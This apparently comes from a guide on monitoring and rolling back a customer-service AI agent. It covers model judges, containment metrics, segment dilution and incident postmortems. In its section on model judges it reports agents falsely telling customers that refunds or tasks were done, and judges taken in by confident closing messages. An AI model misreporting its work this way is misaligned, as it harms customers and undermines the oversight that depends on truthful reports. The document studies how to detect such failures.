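If a fault occurs in 1% of conversations, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including it at least once, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. At three minutes each, reading 50 conversations a day takes an employee two and a half hours, and reaching 300 takes six days. The sample has to be random because complaints and escalations over-represent customers who noticed that something was wrong. The employee also needs the order and payment records, since a refusal based on a misread date looks correct in the transcript.

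People also make mistakes in this work. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second review designed to refute them confirmed 85.

### How often model judges are wrong

A model judge can read everything and may still catch few defects. The same ordering agent had a built-in judge that scored each conversation and an automatic gate that decided whether the conversation passed. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In another batch, it caught two of nine recurring faults.

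Over 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms an order. Its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate ignored the scores anyway and reacted only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. If the notes had triggered the gate, it would have stopped 57% of conversations, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the notes were right.

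Judges do especially badly when an agent claims to have done something it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the task was complete. The agent failed in 22% of the retail conversations, and in 47% of those failures it told the customer that the task was done. So about one retail conversation in ten ended with a false claim, such as that the agent had issued a refund when it hadn't.

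Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Five judge models with five different prompts never exceeded 0.65, even when Advani gave them the full task specification. They tended to accept a confident closing message as proof. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on, and took about a thousandth of a second per conversation. Advani had labelled the false claims partly by their wording, which could favour a word-based classifier, but a similar classifier also did well on a second benchmark whose labels did not depend on text.

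False-alarm rates vary widely in other tests. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that looked only at the outcome falsely flagged 33% of fault-free runs. A 14-billion-parameter judge that checked each step flagged none of them, while a smaller one using the same method flagged them all. Given the margin of error, the larger judge's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4%, which would mean up to 400 false flags a day at the retailer.

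Dip and colleagues gave a judge better evidence, the results of extra queries that tested whether the API's answers were consistent. It then flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones. If the retailer's judge had those error rates and p were the true share of wrong decisions, the share of conversations it flagged would be

0.824 × p + 0.139 × (1 − p)

If the usual 4% of decisions were wrong, the judge would flag 166 of the canary's 1,000 conversations a day, and about four out of five flags would be false. If wrong decisions doubled to 8%, it would flag 194. A hard threshold at twice the usual number of flags would not trip until 28% of decisions were wrong.

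Solving the formula for p corrects for the judge's errors. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With 194 flags in 1,000 conversations, it gives the true rate of 8%. Zhang and colleagues point out that it fails when a gate flags nothing, as theirs did, because there is no signal to correct.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new version as on the old. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), these rates can depend on the conversations being judged and do not in general carry over from one agent to another. Suppose the new version writes longer replies and the judge's false alarm rate rises from 13.9% to 17%. With wrong decisions still at 4%, the judge would flag 196 conversations, and the old correction would estimate wrong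 decisions at 8.3%, so the retailer would roll back a healthy version. Li's check for a changed judge, which re-grades a fixed set of old conversations, would not detect this because the judge has not changed.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends that people audit a random sample from the version under test. The retailer could have the judge grade all 1,000 canary conversations and an employee grade a random 50 of them, which would show roughly how often the judge is wrong on this version. The protocol is a mathematical proposal that has not yet been tested on real agents or with live judges.

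### Known-answer probes and business records

Judging is much easier when the correct answer is known. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge that had the correct answers agreed with human graders on 48 of 50 cases. The retailer can set up such cases using probes, which are test requests from invented customers whose orders allow only one right decision. Software can then compare the agent's decision with the expected one, so a grader may not be needed. Mehta's results suggest repeating each probe. For almost every bug, either all five runs passed or none did, so five failures in a row point to a misreading of the rule rather than chance. However, probes cover only the situations that someone thought of, so an agent that handles 50 invented orders correctly may still fail with a gift card or a split delivery.

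A check against business records works on real conversations. If the agent says it has paid a refund, the payment ledger must contain an entry for that order and amount. Advani's data indirectly support such independent checks. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could see whether the change had taken effect, false claims made up only 3% of failures, though the tasks differed in other ways too. Finding the claim in free text would reintroduce errors. The retailer can avoid this by letting only the payment system write the sentence that confirms a refund.

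Records can also expose a tool that ignores a filter. Suppose a customer has 12 orders, two of them from the last 30 days. The number of recent orders plus the number of older ones should equal the total, 12. If the database ignores the date, it returns 12 for both queries, and the sum is 24. Dip and colleagues ran this check in the code around the agent. Under a fault, 70.1% of answers were still wrong when the code only warned the agent, compared with 1.7% when it withheld the number. Errors fell because the agent mostly replied that it could not determine the count, not because it gave more correct answers. On types of fault that the team devised after finalizing the method, 24.5% of answers were still wrong.

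None of these studies connected a detector to a rollback and measured the result. Their error rates nevertheless support some uses better than others.

| Detector | Measured errors | What it could trigger |
|---|---|---|
| People grading a random sample | 85 of 147 suspected problems confirmed on second review | A revert, once enough grades are in |
| Model judge reading the conversation | AUROC of at most 0.65 for false claims of success | A closer look by a person |
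| Model judge with results of consistency checks | Flags 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones | An alert, if the rate of flags rises |
| Known-answer probes | 48 of 50 gradings agree with people | An automatic revert after repeated failures that the old version does not share |
| Exact checks against records | 1.7% of answers wrong for faults the check covers, 24.5% for new ones | An automatic block on the action, then a restriction |

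The people on call would also learn to ignore a judge whose flags are mostly false. An exact check is safer because it can block one payment without affecting the rest of the service, so a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an employee's time. Even so, the retailer should run such a check for a while without it triggering any action before letting it switch off the refund tool. Dip's team confirmed that the sums added up on only 25 live queries, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 10%, and the sums stop adding up if an order arrives between two queries. If the fault is in the order database, the software should restrict payments rather than revert, because both versions use that database.

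## What do escalations, containment and complaints say about an agent's quality?

Most firms that run a customer-service agent already count how many conversations it passes to an employee (escalations) and how many customers complain. Both counts are available the same day without a grader, so they easily end up in rollback rules. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without an escalation. It equals 100% minus the escalation rate, so tracking both adds no information.

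A contained conversation is one that no employee joined. The customer may have received a refund, or may have closed the window after the agent repeatedly asked for an order number.

### The same movement for opposite reasons

Escalations rise when an agent fails, and also when it rightly recognises its limits. They fall when it improves, and also when customers cannot find the way to a person. At the retailer, the four cases might look like this:

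| Movement | Welcome cause | Cause that calls for a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations rise | The agent passes on damage claims that it used to decide wrongly | The agent can no longer find orders placed without an account |
| Escalations fall | The agent solves requests that it used to pass on | The agent answers requests for a person by repeating the returns policy |

A hard threshold on rising escalations would roll back the version that had started handing damage claims to people. It would never roll back the version that ignores requests for a person, because ignoring them makes that version's figures look better.

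Recording whether the agent or the customer started each escalation helps a team work out why escalations are rising. If the agent hands over more often because of a rule about damaged goods, the team can check whether the rule is sensible. If more customers are typing "let me talk to someone", probably either the agent is failing them or the team has just made the option easier to find.

### How containment can rise while service gets worse

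A false resolution is a conversation that the firm counts as resolved even though the customer's problem remains. Suppose the retailer's old version contains 60% of conversations, and 10% of those are false resolutions. The new version contains 70%, but 25% of those are false resolutions.

| Share of all conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated to an employee | 40% | 30% |
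| Contained | 60% | 70% |
| Contained and truly resolved | 54% | 52.5% |
| Contained and falsely resolved | 6% | 17.5% |

Containment is up ten points, but the agent solves fewer problems than before. On full traffic, 1,750 customers a day would leave with a false resolution, up from 600.

False resolutions are counted separately from the 4% of refund decisions that were wrong, because either can occur without the other. If a customer gives up before the agent decides anything, the case is a false resolution with no wrong decision. The agent can also solve a customer's problem by giving her a refund she wasn't due.

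At 70% containment, the new version would match the old one's 54% of true resolutions only if no more than 23% of its contained conversations were false resolutions. That is a lenient standard, since at that limit false resolutions would rise from 6% to 16% of all conversations. To keep them at 6%, no more than about 9% of the new version's contained conversations could be false resolutions.

The saving in staff time is also smaller than it looks. On full traffic, the new version would send employees 1,000 fewer conversations a day but give 1,150 more customers a false resolution. If 87% of those customers came back and reached an employee, the retailer would save no work. If fewer did, it would save work only because some customers went without help.

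Containment can also affect what a firm pays for its agent. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. A firm that buys on such terms should check whether it is charged for conversations in which the customer gave up.

### Measures that separate the cases

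Repeat contact is the share of customers who return about the same problem within a set period, such as a week. Suppose half of the customers with a false resolution return, along with 5% of those whose problem the agent solved. Of every 1,000 conversations, the old version contains 600, and about 57 of those customers (9.5%) return. The new version contains 700, and about 114 of those customers (16%) return. An improvement in the agent would not easily explain why containment and repeat contact both rose.

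The retailer has to count each repeat contact against the version that handled the first conversation, even if the customer comes back by phone or gets the other version. Matching on the order number excludes customers who come back about something else. Repeat contact still understates the problem, because some customers give up and never come back. It is also slow, since a two-day canary ends before the week is over.

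Reopened tickets give a narrower count. A ticket is the record of one customer's case, and it reopens when the customer replies after the firm has closed it. The reply is almost certainly about the same problem, and it may come within hours. But if the software doesn't let customers reply to a closed chat and they have to start a new one, the rate of reopened tickets is zero however bad the agent is.

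Grading a sample of conversations is the most direct way to measure quality. If an employee checks 100 contained conversations from each version against the order and payment records, she should find about 10 false resolutions from the old version and 25 from the new one. A significance test at the 5% level would detect a difference that large about four times in five. At three minutes each, the 200 conversations would take ten hours to check, so two people could finish within a day. The retailer should also grade some escalated conversations, because only those show whether the agent escalated requests it could have handled.

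Customer ratings are less useful for this purpose because customers like a generous agent, even one that pays refunds it shouldn't. OpenAI ran into a similar problem in 2025 when it gave more weight to ChatGPT users' ratings.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest bank, justified job cuts by claiming that calls had fallen. The union disputed the claim, and the bank reversed the cuts within weeks.

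The bank had put an AI voice bot on its incoming call line in June, according to the union's account in iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate. The bank said this helped customers get help more easily and quickly and freed employees for more complex queries. In July, it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that the bot would replace. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank told the union its AI agents had been reducing call volumes for human workers.

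The Finance Sector Union's members called this "an outright lie". In the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, they describe rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders sent to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and said the bank kept refusing to be open about the numbers.

In August, the bank apologised and let the 45 employees stay, move to other work in the bank or leave with a payment. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quotes the bank's statement at length. In it, the bank says that the first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The quoted passages don't mention calls, but the Finance Sector Union says management admitted that it had not properly considered that an increase in calls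 would continue for months.

Both sides may have been describing real effects, since a bot can handle a larger share of calls while the total number of callers rises, leaving employees busier. Overtime is good evidence that the bank still needed the staff, but it doesn't show that the bot gave poor service. To show that, the bank would have needed to report how many callers rang back about the same problem, and neither side's statements include that figure.

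The bank now has a much higher containment figure for its text chatbot, Hey CommBank. By May 2026, the chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that an outsourcing company had cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's chat service. The containment figure doesn't show how many of the contained conversations were false resolutions. If 10% were, as with the retailer's old version, the chatbot would truly resolve 81% of all conversations. If 25% were, as with the retailer's new version, it would truly resolve about 68%.

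A firm that cuts staff because containment is high also makes a later rollback harder, since fewer employees are left to take over if it has to pause its agent.

### California's 15-minute rule

A California law will require large firms to give customers access to human customer service from 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. The governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 1609, on 28 September 2026. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California.

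The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) requires these firms to offer a simple way to ask for a human employee during regular business hours, such as a menu option or a commonly understood command. Once a customer asks, the firm must make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or else give them an appointment within one business day. An earlier draft, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), allowed only five minutes to connect. After connecting the customer, the firm must try to keep each wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

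The deadline does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and a firm shows good faith by using commercially reasonable standards designed to comply. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law does not give customers a right to sue, though the National Law Review warns that they may try to do so under California's general unfair competition law.

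Escalations at the firms covered will probably rise in January even if their agents don't change. Suppose the retailer is large enough for the law to apply and gives all its customers a button for reaching a person. If escalations under the old version rise from 40% in December to 48% in January, a limit of 44%, set 10% above December's average, would roll back every version the retailer releases in January. Comparing a canary with its control avoids this, provided both versions have the button.

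The button can also improve service while lowering containment. Of every 1,000 conversations, the new version leaves 175 customers with a false resolution. If 50 of them press the button and an employee helps them, containment falls from 70% to 65% and false resolutions fall from 17.5% to 12.5%, while the agent still solves 52.5%. Some customers whom the agent would have helped will press the button too. Their escalations add work for employees but are weak evidence about the agent's quality.

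The retailer will need a new baseline, and January is an awkward month to collect one because people are returning Christmas presents. It could instead introduce the button in November for a random half of conversations. Comparing the two halves would separate the button's effect from the season's.

The deadline also matters when the retailer pauses its agent and sends up to 10,000 conversations a day to employees. The law excuses information technology outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond a firm's reasonable control, but it does not specify whether deliberately switching off a faulty agent counts as either. The appointment option would at least give the retailer a day to work through the queue.

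### What complaints can detect

Most customers with a problem never complain, so complaints are a weak signal on a small canary. Suppose 2% of the retailer's customers with a false resolution complain. The canary's 175 false resolutions a day would then lead to three or four complaints. If the canary were as good as the old version, it would average 1.2 complaints a day, but it would still get three or more by chance on about one day in eight.

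The number of complaints also depends on publicity. If a newspaper article about the retailer's refunds raised the share who complain from 2% to 6%, a healthy canary would receive 3.6 complaints a day, about as many as the faulty one did without the article. Customers of both versions read the same news, so the retailer can correct for publicity by comparing the two versions' complaint rates. It should also file each complaint under the date of the original conversation, since an article can prompt people to complain about something that happened months earlier.

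Complaints almost never reveal errors that favor the customer. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but hardly anyone reports being paid too much.

The text of complaints is often more useful than the count, because it can give an engineer a more specific lead than any error rate or quality score. Three complaints in a day prove little, but if all three mention a gift card, an engineer can place a test order with one and see what the agent does.

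### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

The three faults that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code in spring 2026 show that complaints can be useful but slow. Two of the changes that caused the faults had passed the company's tests, and the third had shown only a small loss of quality, which the company accepted.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | Result of tests before release | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
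| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Slightly less intelligent, much faster | Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Passed code reviews and automated tests | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 4 | No regression | Worse code |

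Anthropic made the first change, lowering the default effort, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. Users soon reported that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most users stayed on the default, and after more complaints the company restored the higher one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* writes that the internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three issues, which isn't quite right for this one, because the evaluations had measured the loss in quality. The complaints showed that users would rather wait for a better answer, a preference that no quality score could have measured.

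The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. It should have cleared the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of the reasons for its actions. The bug also made each request miss the cache, a store of already processed text that makes follow-up requests cheaper. Anthropic believes these misses explain seemingly unrelated complaints from users that their usage limits were running out unexpectedly fast.

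Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model, Opus 4.7, and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6.

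The total number of complaints would have been a poor guide to the effects of these changes. The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and from 10 to 16 April none of the three was live. Each affected a different share of users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, according to Fortune, as cited by InfoQ.

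Anthropic credits users who sent feedback from inside the product, or posted examples that engineers could reproduce, with helping it diagnose the problems. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and reported that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that the postmortem does not confirm every claim in her report, but that the symptoms closely match the three causes it identifies.

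Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the public version of the product and to run a broad set of evaluations on every prompt change. It will also release changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable. A gradual release would make complaints much easier to interpret, because the company could compare complaints from users with and without the change.

A retailer can expect less help from its customers' complaints. Many of Claude Code's users are programmers who work with the agent for hours a day and can inspect its output, yet it still took weeks to trace their complaints to a cause. Someone who returns a coat once a year has no earlier version of the agent to compare with. The retailer can partly make up for this by storing the agent version and the full record of tool calls with every conversation, so that an engineer can start from the exact conversation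 behind a complaint.

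## How can an agent fail one group of customers while the totals look healthy?

A segment is a subgroup of customers or requests, such as people who write in Spanish or paid with a gift card. Suppose 3% of the retailer's customers order from abroad and write dates with the day first. The new version of the refund agent reads "5/6" as 6 May when the customer means 5 June. Wrong decisions in that segment rise from 4% to 20%, and nothing changes for anyone else. The total becomes

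0.97 × 4% + 0.03 × 20% = 4.48%

This effect is called dilution. The segment has 30 of the canary's 1,000 conversations a day, so its wrong decisions rise from about one a day to six. The canary's total rises from 40 to 45, and a rise that small often happens by chance.

### How long detection takes

A standard formula estimates how many conversations each version needs before a test can tell two error rates, p₁ and p₂, apart:

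n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here a depends on the false alarm rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of b depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power. If the retailer grades every canary conversation, the formula gives roughly these times:

| What the retailer tests | Rates compared | Conversations per version | Canary time |
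|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 4% and 4.48% | 28,000 | 28 days |
| The segment alone | 4% and 20% | 60 | 2 days |
| The segment as one of 50 | 4% and 20% | 130 | 4–5 days |

Mixing the segment into the total makes the difference between the rates 33 times smaller, and the formula squares that difference. A milder fault takes much longer to find. If wrong decisions in the segment only doubled, from 4% to 8%, a test on the segment alone would need about 550 conversations per version, or 18 days.

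These figures are all approximate. The formula assumes samples of equal size, but the control has nine times the canary's traffic, and using all of it would cut the 28 days to about 16. The formula is also rough when counts are small, and 60 conversations with the old version contain only two or three wrong decisions. It assumes a single test at the end, so a retailer that wants to check daily needs a sequential test.

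The last row of the table is stricter because watching 50 segments raises the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, the retailer should expect two or three false alarms per release even if nothing is wrong. To correct for this, it can divide the 5% by 50, so that a segment raises an alarm only if its p-value is 0.1% or lower.

The retailer could instead use the 5% level only to decide which conversations an employee reads, then retest the suspicious segments on new conversations before reverting anything. In either case, it should list the segments before the release, because a team that searches the results afterwards for the worst-looking group has in effect tested every group it looked at.

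### Offsetting changes and a changing mix

Suppose the new version fails 20% of the time for the overseas segment, which is 3% of traffic, but its failure rate for everyone else falls from 4% to 3.5%. The total failure rate is then 0.97 × 3.5% + 0.03 × 20%, or 4.0%, the same as under the old version, so the total would not reveal the fault however much traffic the agent handled.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an August 2024 experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, covering 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in a randomly chosen group supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Ratings for these requests fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for the chats still handled by people rose by 0.09, apparently because the workers could give them more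 attention. These changes partly offset each other, and the change in ratings across all chats was not statistically significant.

A shift in the mix of customers can even make a worse version look better, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose the retailer releases a new version first in its phone app, where most requests are simple:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simple requests | 80% | 95% |
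| Wrong decisions on simple requests | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions on complicated requests | 12% | 15% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 4.0% | 3.6% |

The new version is worse at both kinds of request, but its total is better because it gets fewer complicated ones. With the old version's mix of requests, the new version's total would be 5.4%. Assigning customers to versions at random largely prevents this problem during a canary. It can recur when the retailer compares this month's total with last month's, so the retailer should recalculate both totals with the same mix.

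### Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse, but many users noticed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three faults to the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Start in 2025 | Requests affected | Fixed or reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
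| Servers produced corrupted text | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| Servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 for certain, perhaps some of Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September, Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in traffic distribution sent many more requests there, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic gives no shares for the other two faults.

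Routing concentrated the harm because it was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. In 100 conversations of ten messages each, sending 0.8% of messages to the wrong servers would affect eight messages. If those were scattered at random, they would probably fall in eight different conversations. With sticky routing, all eight could fall in one conversation, and that user would get mostly bad answers.

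The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors into some code. The third came from a bug in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The bug affected only certain configurations, and switching debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear.

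Anthropic had been running benchmarks, spot checks and small canary releases. According to the postmortem, its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company relied too heavily on noisy ones. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random, as they did again during Claude Code's problems in spring 2026. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

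The first fault would have been nearly impossible to find in a total because the unaffected conversations would have diluted it. If the rate of wrong decisions rose from 4% to 20% in 0.8% of the retailer's conversations, the overall rate would rise only to 4.13%, and detecting that change would take about 370,000 conversations per version. The retailer should therefore also treat the server, region and tool version used for each conversation as possible segments.

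### Groups that agents serve worse

Researchers can measure how an agent's performance differs between languages by translating the same tasks. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice-agent configurations on 4,500 simulated calls in six languages. Several of the researchers work for Sierra, which sells such agents. Success rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 percentage points of English, but the rate was 14.7 points lower in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. Many calls failed at the identity check. The OpenAI and Google systems found the customer's record in 81–85% of English calls but only 26–56% of Korean ones, often because they mixed up family and given names. The old and new versions of the retailer's agent could share this fault, so the retailer also has to compare Korean conversations with English ones.

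Text agents show smaller gaps. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 699 tasks in 23 languages. Success was 5.7 to 9.5 points lower in languages with little training text, such as Khmer and Tamil, than in widely used ones. The translations into these languages were also slightly worse, which may explain part of the gap. On one set of tasks, agents processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in these languages as in English, so a spending cap based on English conversations would interrupt more conversations in these languages. *LoWAgent* (2026) tested agents that operate websites. Even the model with the smallest losses did 1.5 to 7.3 points worse in four other languages than in English.

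Accents can lower an agent's success rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model's supplier. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, compared clear American speech with a range of accents on 114 retail tasks. Success fell from 48% to 30% with xAI's model, from 71% to 60% with OpenAI's and from 45% to 44% with Google's. The voices were synthetic, so the researchers call the results indicative. At these rates, a retailer that switched from this Google model to xAI's would see success rise from 45% to 48% for callers with clear American speech and fall from 44% to 30% for callers with other accents. If the second group were 10% of callers, overall success would still rise. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares how helpful speech models' answers are to speakers with six accents, and answers to Eastern European-accented speech won only 31.6% of the comparisons.

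An agent can also serve some groups worse when customers type in English. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked real people to complete retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o, an old model. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group. The researchers reviewed a sample of 45 failed conversations and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone and about a quarter to the agent alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from how people understood the instructions, but a retailer would still want to know which customers its agent regularly misunderstands.

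The evidence on disability covers speech recognition rather than complete agents. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria, which impairs the muscular control of speech. For mild dysarthria, the best services had word error rates of about 1–2%. For severe dysarthria, every service had a rate above 51%, so an agent that depended on the transcript would probably fail before it could apply the refund policy.

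Complicated cases are harder for agents too. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the vendor Veris AI, tested 14 voice systems on simulated calls to a utility company. The systems completed 56.3% of calls with two requests, 34.9% with three and 23.8% with four. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of requests may not explain the whole decline. A television in the background cut completion from 38.7% to 8.6%, and no customer record would identify the callers affected.

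### Choosing segments within privacy rules

The retailer should define segments by things it knows before the agent replies, such as the delivery country, the product or the language of the first message. "Customers who became angry" is a poor segment because the agent's replies affect who is in it. In Alibaba's experiment, chats that the software escalated because of frustration were rated 0.93 points lower than similar chats handled by people. If a new version of the agent made more customers slightly angry, these milder cases could raise the segment's average rating even though service had become worse.

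Size also limits the choice of segments, because a segment needs about 1% of traffic to collect 130 canary conversations in two weeks. The retailer can combine smaller segments that share a likely cause of failure, or send a larger share of their traffic to the new version. Sending half of the overseas segment's 300 daily conversations to the new version would provide the 130 within a day, but it would also expose five times as many of those customers to the fault each day.

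Known-answer probes test an agent without putting real customers at risk, but simulated customers may represent some groups badly. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, success rates with simulated users differed from those with real people by an average of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Privacy rules keep firms from tracking some of the most important customer segments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars firms from processing data about health or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A retailer therefore cannot simply label its customers by disability, and guessing a disability from someone's voice would probably fall under the same rule. Instead, it can recruit volunteers who agree to share this information and pay them to test each major version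 of the agent. It can also give every customer a way to report that the agent doesn't understand them.

### Reverting for one segment only

Once the retailer has found the fault in the overseas segment, it can send only those customers back to the old version. If the new version has cut the error rate to 3.5% for everyone else, this brings wrong decisions down to about 352 a day on full traffic, compared with about 400 if the retailer reverts everyone or no one.

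The retailer has to keep the old version running and compatible with its current tools, and the router must recognise the segment before the agent acts. Recognising it is easy here because the delivery country is on the order. But the cause is the day-first date, which some domestic customers also use. Before the retailer leaves the new version running for everyone else, it should send probes with day-first dates from domestic accounts. If the old version has the same fault, the retailer should send the segment to employees instead of reverting.

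Anthropic's partial rollbacks in 2025 were done by model rather than by customer group. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes a notice that Anthropic had reverted a faulty update for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours and was still reverting it for Opus 4. For the compiler bug, Anthropic reverted Haiku 3.5 first, then Opus 3 eight days later after noticing further complaints. It then reverted Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug there. A partial rollback can start where the evidence is strongest, but the team should quickly check everything else that received the same change.

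## What can a firm act on when the harm takes weeks to show?

If the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that she returned her coat too late, she may dispute the payment with her bank next month, let her membership lapse in the spring, or do nothing. A lagging harm is damage that becomes measurable only weeks or months after the agent caused it. A two-day canary ends before most of this damage appears.

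### How late the harms arrive

Some of the best figures on how long harm takes to detect come from card fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) studied a working fraud-detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% were blocked within a day. Blocking a large majority took up to a week or ten days.

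Chargebacks are slower. A chargeback is a card payment that the customer's bank reverses, usually because the customer disputes it. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the delay between the payment and the chargeback request at nearly a month. Customers also request chargebacks for goods that weren't as described, so someone whose refund the agent wrongly refused may well do the same.

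How soon cancellations show up depends on the billing cycle. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about long-run effects. If customers renew every 30 days, an experiment of ordinary length can't give a good measure of how many will stay. On social media, a change in how a platform ranks posts takes about a month to show half its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

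Other harms have no typical delay because how soon they show depends on procedures. A firm overturns a refund decision only after the customer has appealed and someone has reviewed the case. Customers often complain to a regulator after a complaint to the firm has failed, and lawsuits can come years later.

Waiting for chargebacks after a canary would not help much, because the canary covers too few conversations as well as too short a period. Suppose a new version raises the rate of wrong decisions from 4% to 6%, half of all wrong decisions are refusals, and one in ten wrongly refused customers disputes the payment. A two-day canary of 2,000 conversations would eventually lead to about six chargebacks, compared with four under the old version. But the old version would produce six or more about one time in five, so six chargebacks would be weak evidence that the new version is worse.

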